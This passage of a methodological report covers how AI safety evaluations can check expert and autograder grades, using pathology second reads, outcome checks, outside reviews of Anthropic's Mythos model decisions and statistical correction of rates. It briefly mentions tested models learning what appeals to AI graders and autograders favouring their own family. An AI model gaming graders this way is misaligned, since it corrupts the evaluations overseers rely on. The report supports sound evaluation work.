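If A and B had adopted C's habit and given nearly every response a 2 for boundaries, the three psychiatrists would have agreed almost perfectly, but their scores would have contained almost no information about which responses were better. Training can have a milder version of this effect. If a trainer teaches psychiatrists to pass any reply that includes a crisis line, they will agree more often, but they will all pass a reply that gives the number and then validates the user's plan to die.

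An auditor checking whether training worked should therefore measure accuracy as well as agreement. Each grader scores 40 test-set items before the training and a different 40 of similar difficulty afterwards, with half the graders taking the two sets in the opposite order. If kappa rises from 0.5 to 0.8 but the graders match the reference panel's scores no more often than before, the training has mostly taught them to make the same mistakes. The panel should not include the trainer, or the graders may appear more accurate only because they have learned the trainer's opinions. Items with a known answer, such as a protocol with a planted flaw, are better than items that rely on a panel's scores.

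### One standard or several?

The case for training all graders to one standard is mainly practical. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot compare it fairly with another if the graders' philosophies changed between the two evaluations. Pathologists accept the arbitrary two-millimetre rule for DCIS because patients need an answer that does not depend on who read the slide. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts arguably deserve the same consistency from the experts who grade its responses.

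Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, argue that averaging A's and C's scores yields a number that reflects neither expert's judgement, and that choosing to average is itself a choice about which errors to accept. A strict rule on disclaimers may discourage people from relying on an AI, but it may also drive away users who have nobody else to talk to. They recommend measuring agreement on each factor before combining scores, asking experts to state their approach before they start, and sending the most disputed responses for closer human oversight. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) studies how lay raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups use a severity scale, and similarly treats their differences as useful information about which harms to address first.

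The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile because they apply to different kinds of disagreement. Whether a reply included a crisis number, or whether a laboratory step would work, is a question of fact. Graders should be trained to one standard on such questions, and an expert who keeps getting them wrong should not be able to defend the errors as a clinical outlook. Whether a chatbot must always say that it is not a professional is a policy question. Someone at the developer should answer it openly, preferably after hearing from patients as well as psychiatrists, and write the answer into the rubric.

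Until then, the developer should report the results under each standard. If a boundary score of 3 were the pass mark, grader A would have passed all 360 responses and grader C no more than 28. The three psychiatrists' average score was 3.16, which looks like a narrow pass.

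## Using software as the second reader

Every second read described so far takes an expert's time, so auditors have to choose which grades to check. An AI model can read all of them cheaply. There are three main ways to combine it with experts:

- The software reads after the expert. The expert locks a grade, the software gives its own, and someone looks again if the two conflict.
- The software reads first, and the expert confirms or corrects its answer.
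- The software replaces one of two experts, and another person settles any conflicts.

The first arrangement saves no reading time, but it keeps the expert's grade independent. The second is faster, but seeing the first answer can sway the expert, as it sways human second readers. The third saves one expert reading per item but removes a person who might have noticed something the software cannot detect.

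### Software after the pathologist

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes how three English hospitals tried the first arrangement on prostate biopsies. They used Paige Prostate, a commercial program that marks suspicious tissue and suggests a Grade Group, a score from 1 to 5 for how aggressive a cancer looks. In one phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals diagnosed 386 cases and locked their reports before opening the software's results. If the results conflicted with the report, the pathologist had to order another stain or ask a colleague. This rule did not apply to conflicts between Grade Groups 4 and 5, which seldom affect treatment.

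| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Conflicts reviewed because the protocol required it | 142 of 386 (37%) |
| Further cases reviewed by choice | 16 of 386 (4%) |
| Final report changed | 21 of 386 (5.4%) |
| Change could have affected the patient's care | 5 of 386 (1.3%) |
| Benign cases that the software flagged | 22 of 65 (34%) |
| Cancers or suspicious cases that the software missed | 11 of 321 (3%) |

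Pathologists changed about one report for every seven or eight cases they reviewed. Nineteen of these changes were to the Grade Group, and the final grade matched the software's in only nine of them. In two cases, the software proposed a higher grade than the pathologist had given, and the review ended with a lower one. The software seems to have helped largely by making people look again. Some of these reports might have changed on any second look, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

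Knowing that the software would follow also affected the first read. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious spot, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. The pathologist expected the software to flag the spot, so left it as benign for the time being. The software did flag it, and it was cancer. The study counts this as a changed diagnosis, but without the software the pathologist would probably have ordered the stain anyway.

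The study has other limits. The colleague who gave a second opinion could see both earlier answers. The protocol did not require anyone to re-read cases on which the pathologist and the software agreed, so the study can't show how often both were wrong. The study measured the software's accuracy against the final report, which the software had influenced. Employees of Paige, the company that makes the software, helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data. The third hospital gave up on this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long.

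### How false alarms add up

Software often looks better on single slides than on whole cases. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), a different program found all 109 cancers among 150 prostate slides and flagged three of the 41 benign ones, or 7%. The consensus of 11 pathologists missed two cancers and flagged two benign slides. But a prostate case has many slides, and a false alarm on any one of them is enough to flag the case. If each slide independently had a 7% chance of a false alarm, a benign case with eight slides would have a 44% chance of at least one.

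The same arithmetic applies to long rubrics. Anthropic's protocol trial had 18 critical-failure gates. An autograder with a 2% false-alarm rate at each gate would report at least one false failure in 30% of flawless protocols. An auditor should therefore measure false alarms per protocol as well as per rubric item.

Alerts can also be one-sided. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (2022) describes software that re-read 5,954 routine breast cases after the pathologist. It raised an alert only when its finding was more serious than the pathologist's. It flagged possible invasive cancer in 272 cases first diagnosed as benign and 81 first diagnosed as DCIS or atypia. Such a system can catch only under-grading, so software that checks expert grades in AI safety evaluations should flag conflicts in both directions.

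A software alert can change an expert's diagnosis without showing whether the old or new one is correct. In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (2021), the software flagged 34 slides that a pathologist had called benign, and none contained a missed cancer. Two reviewers then re-examined suspicious images, knowing that the software had flagged them and where. For about half the images, at least one reviewer changed the diagnosis from benign to atypia. The reviewers may have noticed something real or been swayed by the software's mark.

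### Software first, or instead of a reader

In the last phase of the English prostate study, pathologists could see the software's results from the start. The share of cases needing extra stains fell at all three hospitals, from 39% to 24% at one of them. That hospital also reported cases about 30 hours sooner, but the other two had no statistically significant change in reporting time. These savings are useful, but they do not show that the diagnoses were more accurate.

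Experts who start from the software's answer can adopt its mistakes. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), eight pathologists each read 115 cases with AI help. They missed the diagnosis in 35 of the 920 readings. The software was also wrong in 19 of those, which all came from six cases. In five of the readings, the pathologists had found the carcinoma when they read the slide without help. The software had reported low confidence on all six cases, so low confidence is a good reason to send an item to an independent expert.

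In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), AI replaced the first of two readers of breast X-rays. The human second reader missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed it in 32 of those 45, so a rule that reviews only conflicts could not have found them. In the other 13, the AI and the human disagreed, and a third reader could have settled the conflict.

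Software and experts may miss the same cases because those cases are hard for anyone. For *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (2025), a pathologist re-read 22 slides on which the software had missed cancer. The researchers mixed in 12 other slides to hide what the 22 had in common. Without extra stains, the pathologist could not reach a definite diagnosis on 16 of the 22 and called another benign.

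Removing the expert is even riskier. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (2025) examined software that might one day report normal colon biopsies by itself. In an initial count across 5,054 slides, the software raised 116 false alarms and missed 230 abnormal slides, about one in nine of all abnormal slides. A pathologist would catch the false alarms, but nobody would check the missed slides, because the software would have reported them as normal.

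For its 2026 guideline, the College of American Pathologists asked, among other questions, whether AI changes the rate of diagnostic error. Neither of the guideline's two recommendations mentions AI, so the College has not recommended for or against software as a second reader. The guideline came out in April, a month before the English prostate results.

### How close do autograders come to experts?

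For RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways to set up an autograder:

- Single rubric: one prompt contains the instructions, the scale and the response.
- Metaprompting: an AI model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the autograder checks each required element separately and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: an AI model splits the rubric into smaller criteria with different weights.
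- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on practice examples written by AI.

They tested these on four sets of work that experts had graded: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. They measured normalized mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the autograder's grade and the expert's, divided by the length of the scale. Suppose experts give three replies 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the autograder gives them 2, 3 and 3. The gaps are 1, 0 and 2, which average 1. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a length of 4, so the normalized error is 0.25.

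These were the errors for GPT-4.1, the best of the five models tested with a single rubric on three of the four tasks:

| Task | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Criteria decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | – | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | – | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | – | 0.122 |
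| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | – | 0.188 |

The reported 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error from using a single rubric mostly measures the benefit of a better model, because the baseline autograders also used a single rubric but were weaker models. The table is better evidence for the single rubric, which was best or nearly best on every task. There were exceptions among the other models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which checking items separately reduced the error on biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155.

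An autograder can also get a low error without telling good responses from bad ones. With prompt optimisation, four models had the same error on the DNA task, 0.188. They probably all gave the same grades, perhaps one grade for every response. An auditor should always compare an autograder's error with the error from giving every response the same grade.

For comparison with GPT-4.1, three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the assistants' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Three people per task cannot represent non-experts in general, and Dev and colleagues call the comparison a preliminary pilot. A safety auditor would learn more from measuring how far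 one expert's grades are from the other experts' average, then checking whether the autograder comes as close.

The autograder cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts, so using it to read everything is practical. The five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may well make smaller errors.

### When the task requires judgement

Newer models still do poorly on at least one kind of expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

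To build the test, ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart out of five and was strongly confident about. They calculated the 77% on these relatively clear-cut pairs by comparing the researcher's choices with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so one expert's preference is a poor reference grade for an ordinary pair.

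Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

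With 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as only narrowly above chance. The other models they tested scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing.

A reader who commented on *TASTE* objected that the comparison was unfair to both the researchers and the models, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little reasoning. Both might do better with more effort. Choosing between research proposals is also harder to check than finding a missing crisis number, so these results do not rule out autograders for simpler tasks. A developer has to test the autograder on the particular judgement it will make.

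### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a developer tunes an autograder on a psychiatrist's earlier grades, and it then matches her on 90% of replies. That match is weak evidence that the grades are right. Grader C, described in the previous section, gave 92% of responses a 2 for boundaries. Software that learned to give every response a 2 would match C 92% of the time, even on new responses, without judging any of them. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often relied on similar shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The auditor should compare a tuned autograder with experts whose grades were not used to tune it, and test it on items with known answers.

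The autograder may also share the tested model's blind spots. If both learned the same false claim about a laboratory technique, the model will put it in a plan and the autograder will accept it. An expert who reads quickly may accept it too, because the plan is fluent and the error is obscure. The two grades will then agree, and the audit will miss a mistake it was meant to find. Tested models may learn what appeals to AI graders, too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, though that is one commentator's impression.

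Another known problem is self-preference, in which a model favours its own writing or that of related models. An auditor can test for it by having experts and the autograder score replies from several companies' models. Suppose the experts give the autograder's own family an average of 3.2 and another family 3.4, while the autograder gives them 3.9 and 3.6. The autograder scores its own family 0.7 points higher than the experts do and the other family 0.2 points higher, a bias of 0.5 points towards its own. RAND's biology task could not reveal this bias because a Mistral model wrote all the answers and the autograders came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

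Using an autograder from another company reduces the risk of self-preference, but the models may still share blind spots because companies train them on much of the same text. The four AI systems that scored simulated counselling sessions, described earlier, all gave higher scores than the experts did.

### Flagging conflicts and sampling agreements

A workable design uses the autograder to find doubtful grades and leaves the decisions to experts:

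1. An expert grades each response and locks the grade without seeing the autograder's.
2. The autograder grades every response with one clear rubric. The auditor fixes its version and prompt in advance.
3. The auditor selects every conflict, every response on which the autograder had low confidence, and a random share of the agreements.
4. A second expert grades these in one shuffled queue, blind to both earlier grades and to the reason for selection.
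5. If the second expert disagrees with a grade that the first expert and the autograder shared, a panel decides.

The random share is essential because it gives the joint error rate, the share of agreed grades that are wrong. Suppose psychiatrists have graded 2,000 replies as safe or dangerous, and the autograder was confident about all of them:

| First expert / autograder | Replies | Re-read | First grade wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
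|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / dangerous | 160 | 160 | 24 | 24 |
| Dangerous / safe | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe / safe | 1,700 | 250 | 4 | 27 |
| Dangerous / dangerous | 100 | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 2,000 | 500 | 40 | 65 |

The conflicts reveal 34 wrong grades, so an auditor who checked only the conflicts would report an error rate of 1.7%. The random share suggests about 31 more errors among the 1,800 agreements (a joint error rate of 1.7%), which brings the overall rate to about 3.3%. The autograder also passed more than half of the dangerous replies that the first experts passed.

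The estimate of 27 is rough, because four errors in 250 replies give a 95% interval of about 7 to 69 errors among the 1,700. Even if the second expert had found none, there could still be about 20. The true number may also be higher because the second expert can make the same mistake as the first two readers. Adding some items with planted flaws to the queue would show how often that happens.

The auditor should run a pilot to find out how many conflicts to expect. If the autograder flagged safe replies as often as the prostate software flagged benign cases, it would produce more than 600 conflicts in a batch like this, and the second experts might give up as the third hospital did. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces the workload but leaves more errors among the agreements, so the auditor should then increase the random share.

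None of the studies above tested this whole design on AI safety grades, but the developer can use each batch to check whether the autograder helps find errors. In the example, the second expert found an error in 17% of the conflicts and 2% of the sampled agreements. If the two rates were about the same, the autograder would be no better than random sampling at finding errors, and the developer could stop using it.

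## Checking grades against outcomes and outside reviewers

Second reads, consensus panels and software mostly compare one opinion with another, so they can miss a mistake that everyone makes. Pathologists sometimes find such mistakes later, when the course of the patient's disease shows that the diagnosis was wrong. They also have people outside the department that made the diagnosis re-read the slides. AI developers can copy both checks, though with more difficulty.

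### What comes after the biopsy

One common check on a needle biopsy diagnosis is later surgery. If the surgeon removes the whole lump, the pathologist has far more tissue to examine. Romanoff and colleagues expect this larger sample to give the true diagnosis in most cases.

A biopsy can disagree with the surgical specimen even when the pathologist read it correctly. If the needle passed through atypia and missed DCIS a few millimetres away, the pathologist who reported atypia was right about the tissue on the slide. Someone has to re-read the original slide to tell a reading error from a sampling error. That person should not know what the surgical specimen showed, because ambiguous cells look more like cancer to someone who knows that cancer was there.

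Surgery cannot always show which of two diagnoses was right. In the New York study described earlier, specialists changed three diagnoses from DCIS to atypia. In all three cases, the tissue that surgeons then removed contained neither, only changes left by the biopsy, probably because the needle had already taken out the whole lesion.

In cervical screening, laboratories compare smears with tissue from later biopsies. US rules require this comparison for any smear that a laboratory reported as a high-grade lesion or cancer, if a biopsy report is available. The laboratory must also re-examine any normal smears it holds from the same woman from the previous five years. If it finds a significant error that affects her current care, it must amend the old report. Re-examining normal smears matters because doctors rarely biopsy women whose smears are normal, so comparison with biopsies alone would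 mostly reveal false alarms.

Genetic tests can also confirm or contradict a diagnosis, since some tumours carry a characteristic mutation. But a test is a weaker check if its makers tuned it to match pathologists' diagnoses, because it may then repeat the pathologists' mistakes.

A department can also count its amended reports. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed, so a careful department that re-reads old slides may have a higher amendment rate than a careless one. AI developers amend reports too. Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, removing a quotation from the wrong model and updating an outside group's findings. None of the listed corrections concerned expert grades, but this is weak evidence that the grades were right, because few people outside the company could have checked them.

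### When treatment hides the answer

The later course of a disease is an imperfect check on a diagnosis, because doctors act on the diagnosis and so change what happens next. Suppose pathologists call 100 borderline breast lesions DCIS and another 100 atypia. Surgeons remove the DCIS, which prevents three-quarters of the invasive cancers in that group, while the women with atypia have only regular scans.

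| | Invasive cancers without treatment | Invasive cancers that occur |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists cannot tell the lesions apart: DCIS | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Pathologists cannot tell the lesions apart: atypia | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Pathologists can tell them apart: DCIS | 32 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Pathologists can tell them apart: atypia | 8 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

Atypia looks like the more dangerous diagnosis if the pathologists have no skill, while the two diagnoses look equally dangerous if they are skilled. In either case, the outcomes alone are not enough to judge how good the pathologists are.

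Safeguards also make it hard to check AI grades against outcomes. If experts grade a model as dangerous and the developer blocks most requests about biology, a year without an attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that the grade was too high.

### What could contradict an expert's grade?

For laboratory plans, the nearest thing to a surgical specimen is an experiment. Nobody should test a weapons plan this way, but a developer can have experts grade harmless protocols and then pay a laboratory to follow them. Suppose experts grade 60 protocols and the laboratory tries them all:

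| Experts' grade | Protocols | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will work | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Will fail | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The experts are right about 42 of the 60, or 70%. The six protocols that the experts failed but that worked are the most worrying, because the same mistake on a weapons plan would make a capable model look harmless. A laboratory that tried only the protocols the experts had passed, to save money, would never find them. The technicians should not know the grades. The batch should also include some protocols that have worked before, because poor technique can make a good protocol fail.

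Anthropic already scores some automated tests against measurements. For one test of Mythos 5.1, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The model predicted which variants would assemble properly, and Dyno compared the predictions with laboratory results, so the score did not depend on an expert's opinion. But Anthropic calls this test "necessary but insufficient" because it covers only a small part of the work that worries the company, and experts still have to judge the rest.

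A different automated test shows the danger of scoring without measurements. The test checks whether a model can design DNA that evades the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic warns that the scoring software may reject approaches that could work and accept designs that would fail, and it plans to drop the test.

More material is not enough to check grades if people judge it in the same way. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an uplift trial to validate its expert red-teamers' findings. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, whereas the red-teamers had consistently built largely feasible scenarios. The trial gave graders more to read, much as surgery gives pathologists more tissue, but it could not reveal a misconception that the graders and red-teamers shared.

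Outcomes are even harder to use in mental health. A developer could ask consenting users whether they later contacted a crisis line, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suicide is also rare enough that even a bad set of replies might cause no visible change in deaths. No developer could ethically keep giving people replies it believed to be dangerous in order to see what happened.

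Developers could also check grades against cases of real misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a 154-page Anthropic report with case studies of scientific researchers using its models for this purpose. After learning of such a case, the developer could have other experts re-read earlier responses on the same topic that graders had called safe, as laboratories re-read old smears. But known cases can't give an error rate, because a company knows only about the misuse it detects.

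### Computer tests and a real laboratory

Two studies of novices suggest how much results on computer-based tests can differ from results in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience questions and computer tasks from eight test sets. Ten alternated between using AI and only the internet, and the other 47 typically did one task under one condition. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

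The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI. The AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Across all the tasks, the estimated success rate was 1.42 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

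Together, the studies are a good reason not to treat a high score on a computer test as proof that someone could do the task. A novice who picks the right answer on a screen may lack the practical skill to do the work, or may not notice when a step has gone wrong.

The contrast does not show that expert graders are wrong. Most of the test sets that Zhang and colleagues used were multiple-choice, so expert grading had little effect on the scores. The laboratory result doesn't rule out a large benefit, since its interval includes success rates more than twice as high. The two ratios also measure different things, for different people doing different tasks, and the models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026.

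A laboratory trial could test graders if each novice wrote a plan before starting and experts predicted which plans would succeed. Neither study was designed to do this. An experienced technician should also carry out a sample of the plans. If the technician succeeds where the novice failed, the novice's technique was probably at fault, and an expert who predicted success may have judged the plan correctly.

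### When a second hospital reads the slides

When no outcome is available, another opinion is more informative if it comes from people who do not share the first team's habits or interests. Pathologists often get such an opinion when a patient changes hospital. Romanoff and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 in which half of 126 hospitals required their own pathologists to review outside slides before surgery. The share was 75% among academic referral centres and 30% among community hospitals.

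How often these reviews change a diagnosis depends heavily on what researchers count as a change. *Changes in breast cancer therapy because of pathology second opinions* (Staradub, Messenger and colleagues, 2002) counted any new information, including details the first report had left out, such as the tumour's grade. The 1999 and 2012 figures below come from Romanoff and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, and the last row repeats their own New York study for comparison.

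| Slides reviewed | Diagnosis or details changed | Treatment changed |
|---|---|---|
| 6,171 cases of all kinds, 1999 | 1.4% | – |
| 346 breast cancers, 2002 | 80% | 7.8% (surgery) |
| 405 early breast cancers, 2012 | 20% | 6% (drugs or radiation) |
| 430 breast specimens, 2014 | 17% | 10% (surgery) |

The three breast studies differ much less on treatment than on diagnosis, which is another reason for an AI audit to count changed decisions as well as changed grades.

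Some apparently minor changes in diagnosis affected surgery. In the 2014 study, nearly half of the changes in surgery came from replacing one benign diagnosis with another, and 14 of those 20 changes made an operation unnecessary. Diagnoses from prestigious institutions also warranted review. Specialists changed 21% of diagnoses from other university hospitals, 19% from community hospitals and 8% from commercial laboratories, although these sources may have sent different kinds of cases.

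Review on transfer is most useful when it is compulsory. In the 2012 study, reviewers saw only 45% of the eligible patients' slides, because patients, doctors or hospitals decided whether to request a review. The first laboratory's error rate on the other 55% could have been higher or lower. An AI developer that chooses which grades to show outsiders would create the same uncertainty, and it would have more reason than the patients, doctors or hospitals did to choose favourable ones.

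### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

AI developers have no equivalent routine, but in September 2026 a group of outsiders published a review of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model probably could not replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. But they objected that this conclusion depended too much on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They were also highly concerned that Anthropic had not asked a third party to check the conclusion.

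The system card largely supports these objections. It describes ratings from three chemistry experts, compared with two for Mythos Preview. External experts joined the red-teaming panels, independent experts graded the crop-protection exercise, and Dyno scored the automated tests it had helped create. But the chemical and biological section does not describe anyone outside Anthropic examining all the evidence and reaching a separate conclusion. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had at least given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for these risks.

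The reviewers had only the published evidence, like a pathologist who reads a colleague's report without the slides. Such a pathologist may spot weak reasoning but cannot find a misread biopsy. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic therefore does little to confirm the individual grades.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Two months later, it released Mythos 5.2. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new system card describe an exercise with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, compared with five teams in the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1. They do not mention more graders or an independent check, so they give no sign that the company changed the practice the reviewers had criticised. No report in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology but asks what score would have changed it. An outside reviewer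 would also need to know that score, because without it nobody can tell which grading errors matter.

Anthropic has allowed closer scrutiny of a different risk. It gave METR, an independent evaluator, non-public material to review part of its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences. METR was judging an argument rather than re-grading plans, but the arrangement would suit expert grading well because it lets a reviewer examine confidential evidence and publish a conclusion.

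### Graders with a stake in the result

An outside reader may have interests too. Three of the researchers in the 2014 slide study were pathologists at the hospital whose second opinions the study counted as corrections. They declared no conflicts of interest, but a hospital that specialises in second opinions looks better when those opinions change the original diagnosis.

In AI, an employee who owns shares in the developer could lose money if grading a model as dangerous delays its release, and a contractor may hope for more work. Conflicts can also run the other way, since a biosecurity organisation may find it easier to raise money if models look dangerous. Most of Zhang and colleagues' team worked at Scale AI, which sells testing services to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create some of the tests. To protect the results, the team withheld most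 of the answers from the members who collected the data.

Using software as the reviewer does not remove the conflict of interest if the developer trained that software. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, which Anthropic trained, of the company's assessment of risks from misaligned AI. Such a review may find errors, but an auditor should not count it as independent.

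A developer can look for bias by having employees and outsiders grade the same plans blind, but the result is hard to interpret with very few graders. Suppose experts' severity varies with a standard deviation of half a point, for reasons unrelated to their employer. The average severity of two employees will then differ from that of two outsiders by more than half a point about a third of the time. With ten people in each group, a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time. Few developers could find 20 such experts, so it is better to limit conflicts from the start. For example, a government institute could choose the graders and pay them a fixed fee, which the developer would fund whatever the result.

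Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. This requirement would be more useful if developers could not choose evaluators they expected to be lenient.

### Secrecy and scarce experts

Outsiders can't simply download and grade the plans, because some could help a real attacker. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological risk is harder to observe and measure than cyber risk, and that little infrastructure exists for making careful decisions about it.

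Tests with fixed answers partly avoid the problem because they do not require anyone to circulate a weapons plan. SecureBio has tested an unreleased model on four such sets of questions. But these tests do not check the experts who grade plans. Safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. Two older models in SecureBio's comparison refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of the sets.

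According to Anthropic's product page, only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Outsiders should still be able to re-grade the plans, because they don't need access to the model to do so, just as a pathologist can re-read slides without seeing the patient. An expert with the right clearance could grade the plans in a secure room and take nothing away. The developer could then report that outsiders had re-read 22 plans and changed three grades, without publishing any part of the plans. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers how developers should report such evaluations.

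The outside review would take a modest 132 hours in total if two experts each re-read 22 plans at three hours per plan. Finding independent experts is harder in such a small field, so the developer should reserve some for this review before it recruits the main panel.

Developers could also lend each other graders, although a rival's employee might grade too harshly. To check for this, the auditor could mix plans from both companies, remove the names, and include some harmless protocols with known results.

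Outside review of grades, like the re-reading of slides at a new hospital, should not depend on whether anyone at the first institution has doubts. A developer could commit in advance to an outside review whenever the median uplift grade is within a point of a threshold or two experts differ by at least two points. Under either rule, the Mythos 5.1 grades would have gone to an outside reader, because the biologists' median was 2, the threshold for Mythos Preview, and the chemists' grades were about three points apart.

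## Carrying grader error into the reported result

The checks described so far can show roughly how often graders miss dangerous replies and how often they flag safe ones. The developer should adjust its published result for those error rates. Suppose psychiatrists rate 165 of a model's 2,000 replies dangerous, an observed rate of 8.25%. Some of the 165 are false alarms, and some of the other 1,835 are dangerous.

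### Correcting the rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for disease surveys that use an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous responses that graders catch, and specificity is the share of safe ones that they clear. With the error rates from the adjudication example, 70% and 95%, the result is:

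(0.0825 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0325 / 0.65 = 0.05

The corrected rate is 5%. Working forwards confirms this. If 100 of the 2,000 replies are dangerous, the graders catch 70 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the 1,900 safe ones. That makes 165 flags, more than half of which are false alarms.

The correction can also raise a rate:

| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | −3.1% |
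| 5% | 0% |
| 8.25% | 5% |
| 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 40% | 53.8% |

Graders with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 5% of a batch even if every reply is safe. If they flag only 3% of 2,000 replies, the corrected rate of unsafe replies is negative, which is impossible, and the error rates from the test set probably do not apply to this batch. The auditor should find out why before anyone publishes a rate of zero.

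Grading errors also shrink the apparent difference between models. If a second model's true rate is 2%, the same graders will flag 6.3% of its replies. The first model is 2.5 times as likely to give a dangerous reply, but graders will flag its replies only 1.3 times as often.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate is only as good as the error rates behind it. If the 70% comes from 14 of 20 dangerous test items, its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%. With everything else held fixed, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 8%. Suppose also that the 95% comes from 190 of 200 safe test items:

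| Source of uncertainty | Evidence | Range for the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous replies caught | 14 of 20 | 4% to 8% |
| Share of safe replies cleared | 190 of 200 | 0% to 9% |
| Chance in the batch | 165 of 2,000 | 3% to 7% |
| All three together | | About 0% to 10% |

The false-alarm rate matters most, even though the auditor tested it on ten times as many items as it used for sensitivity. Because almost all the replies are safe, one extra percentage point of false alarms adds 19 flags, while one extra point of sensitivity adds only one. Raising the number of safe test items to 1,000 would narrow the combined interval to about 2% to 8%, but raising the number of dangerous ones to 100 would hardly change it.

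It may be cheaper to have an expert panel re-read all 165 flagged replies. If the panel confirms that 70 are dangerous, the auditor divides by the 70% sensitivity to account for those the graders missed, and again estimates 100 dangerous replies. Sensitivity is now the main uncertainty, so testing graders on more dangerous items does help. If they caught 70 of 100 instead of 14 of 20, the range for the rate of dangerous replies would shrink from 4–8% to about 4.4–5.8%, before allowing for chance in the batch or mistakes by the panel.

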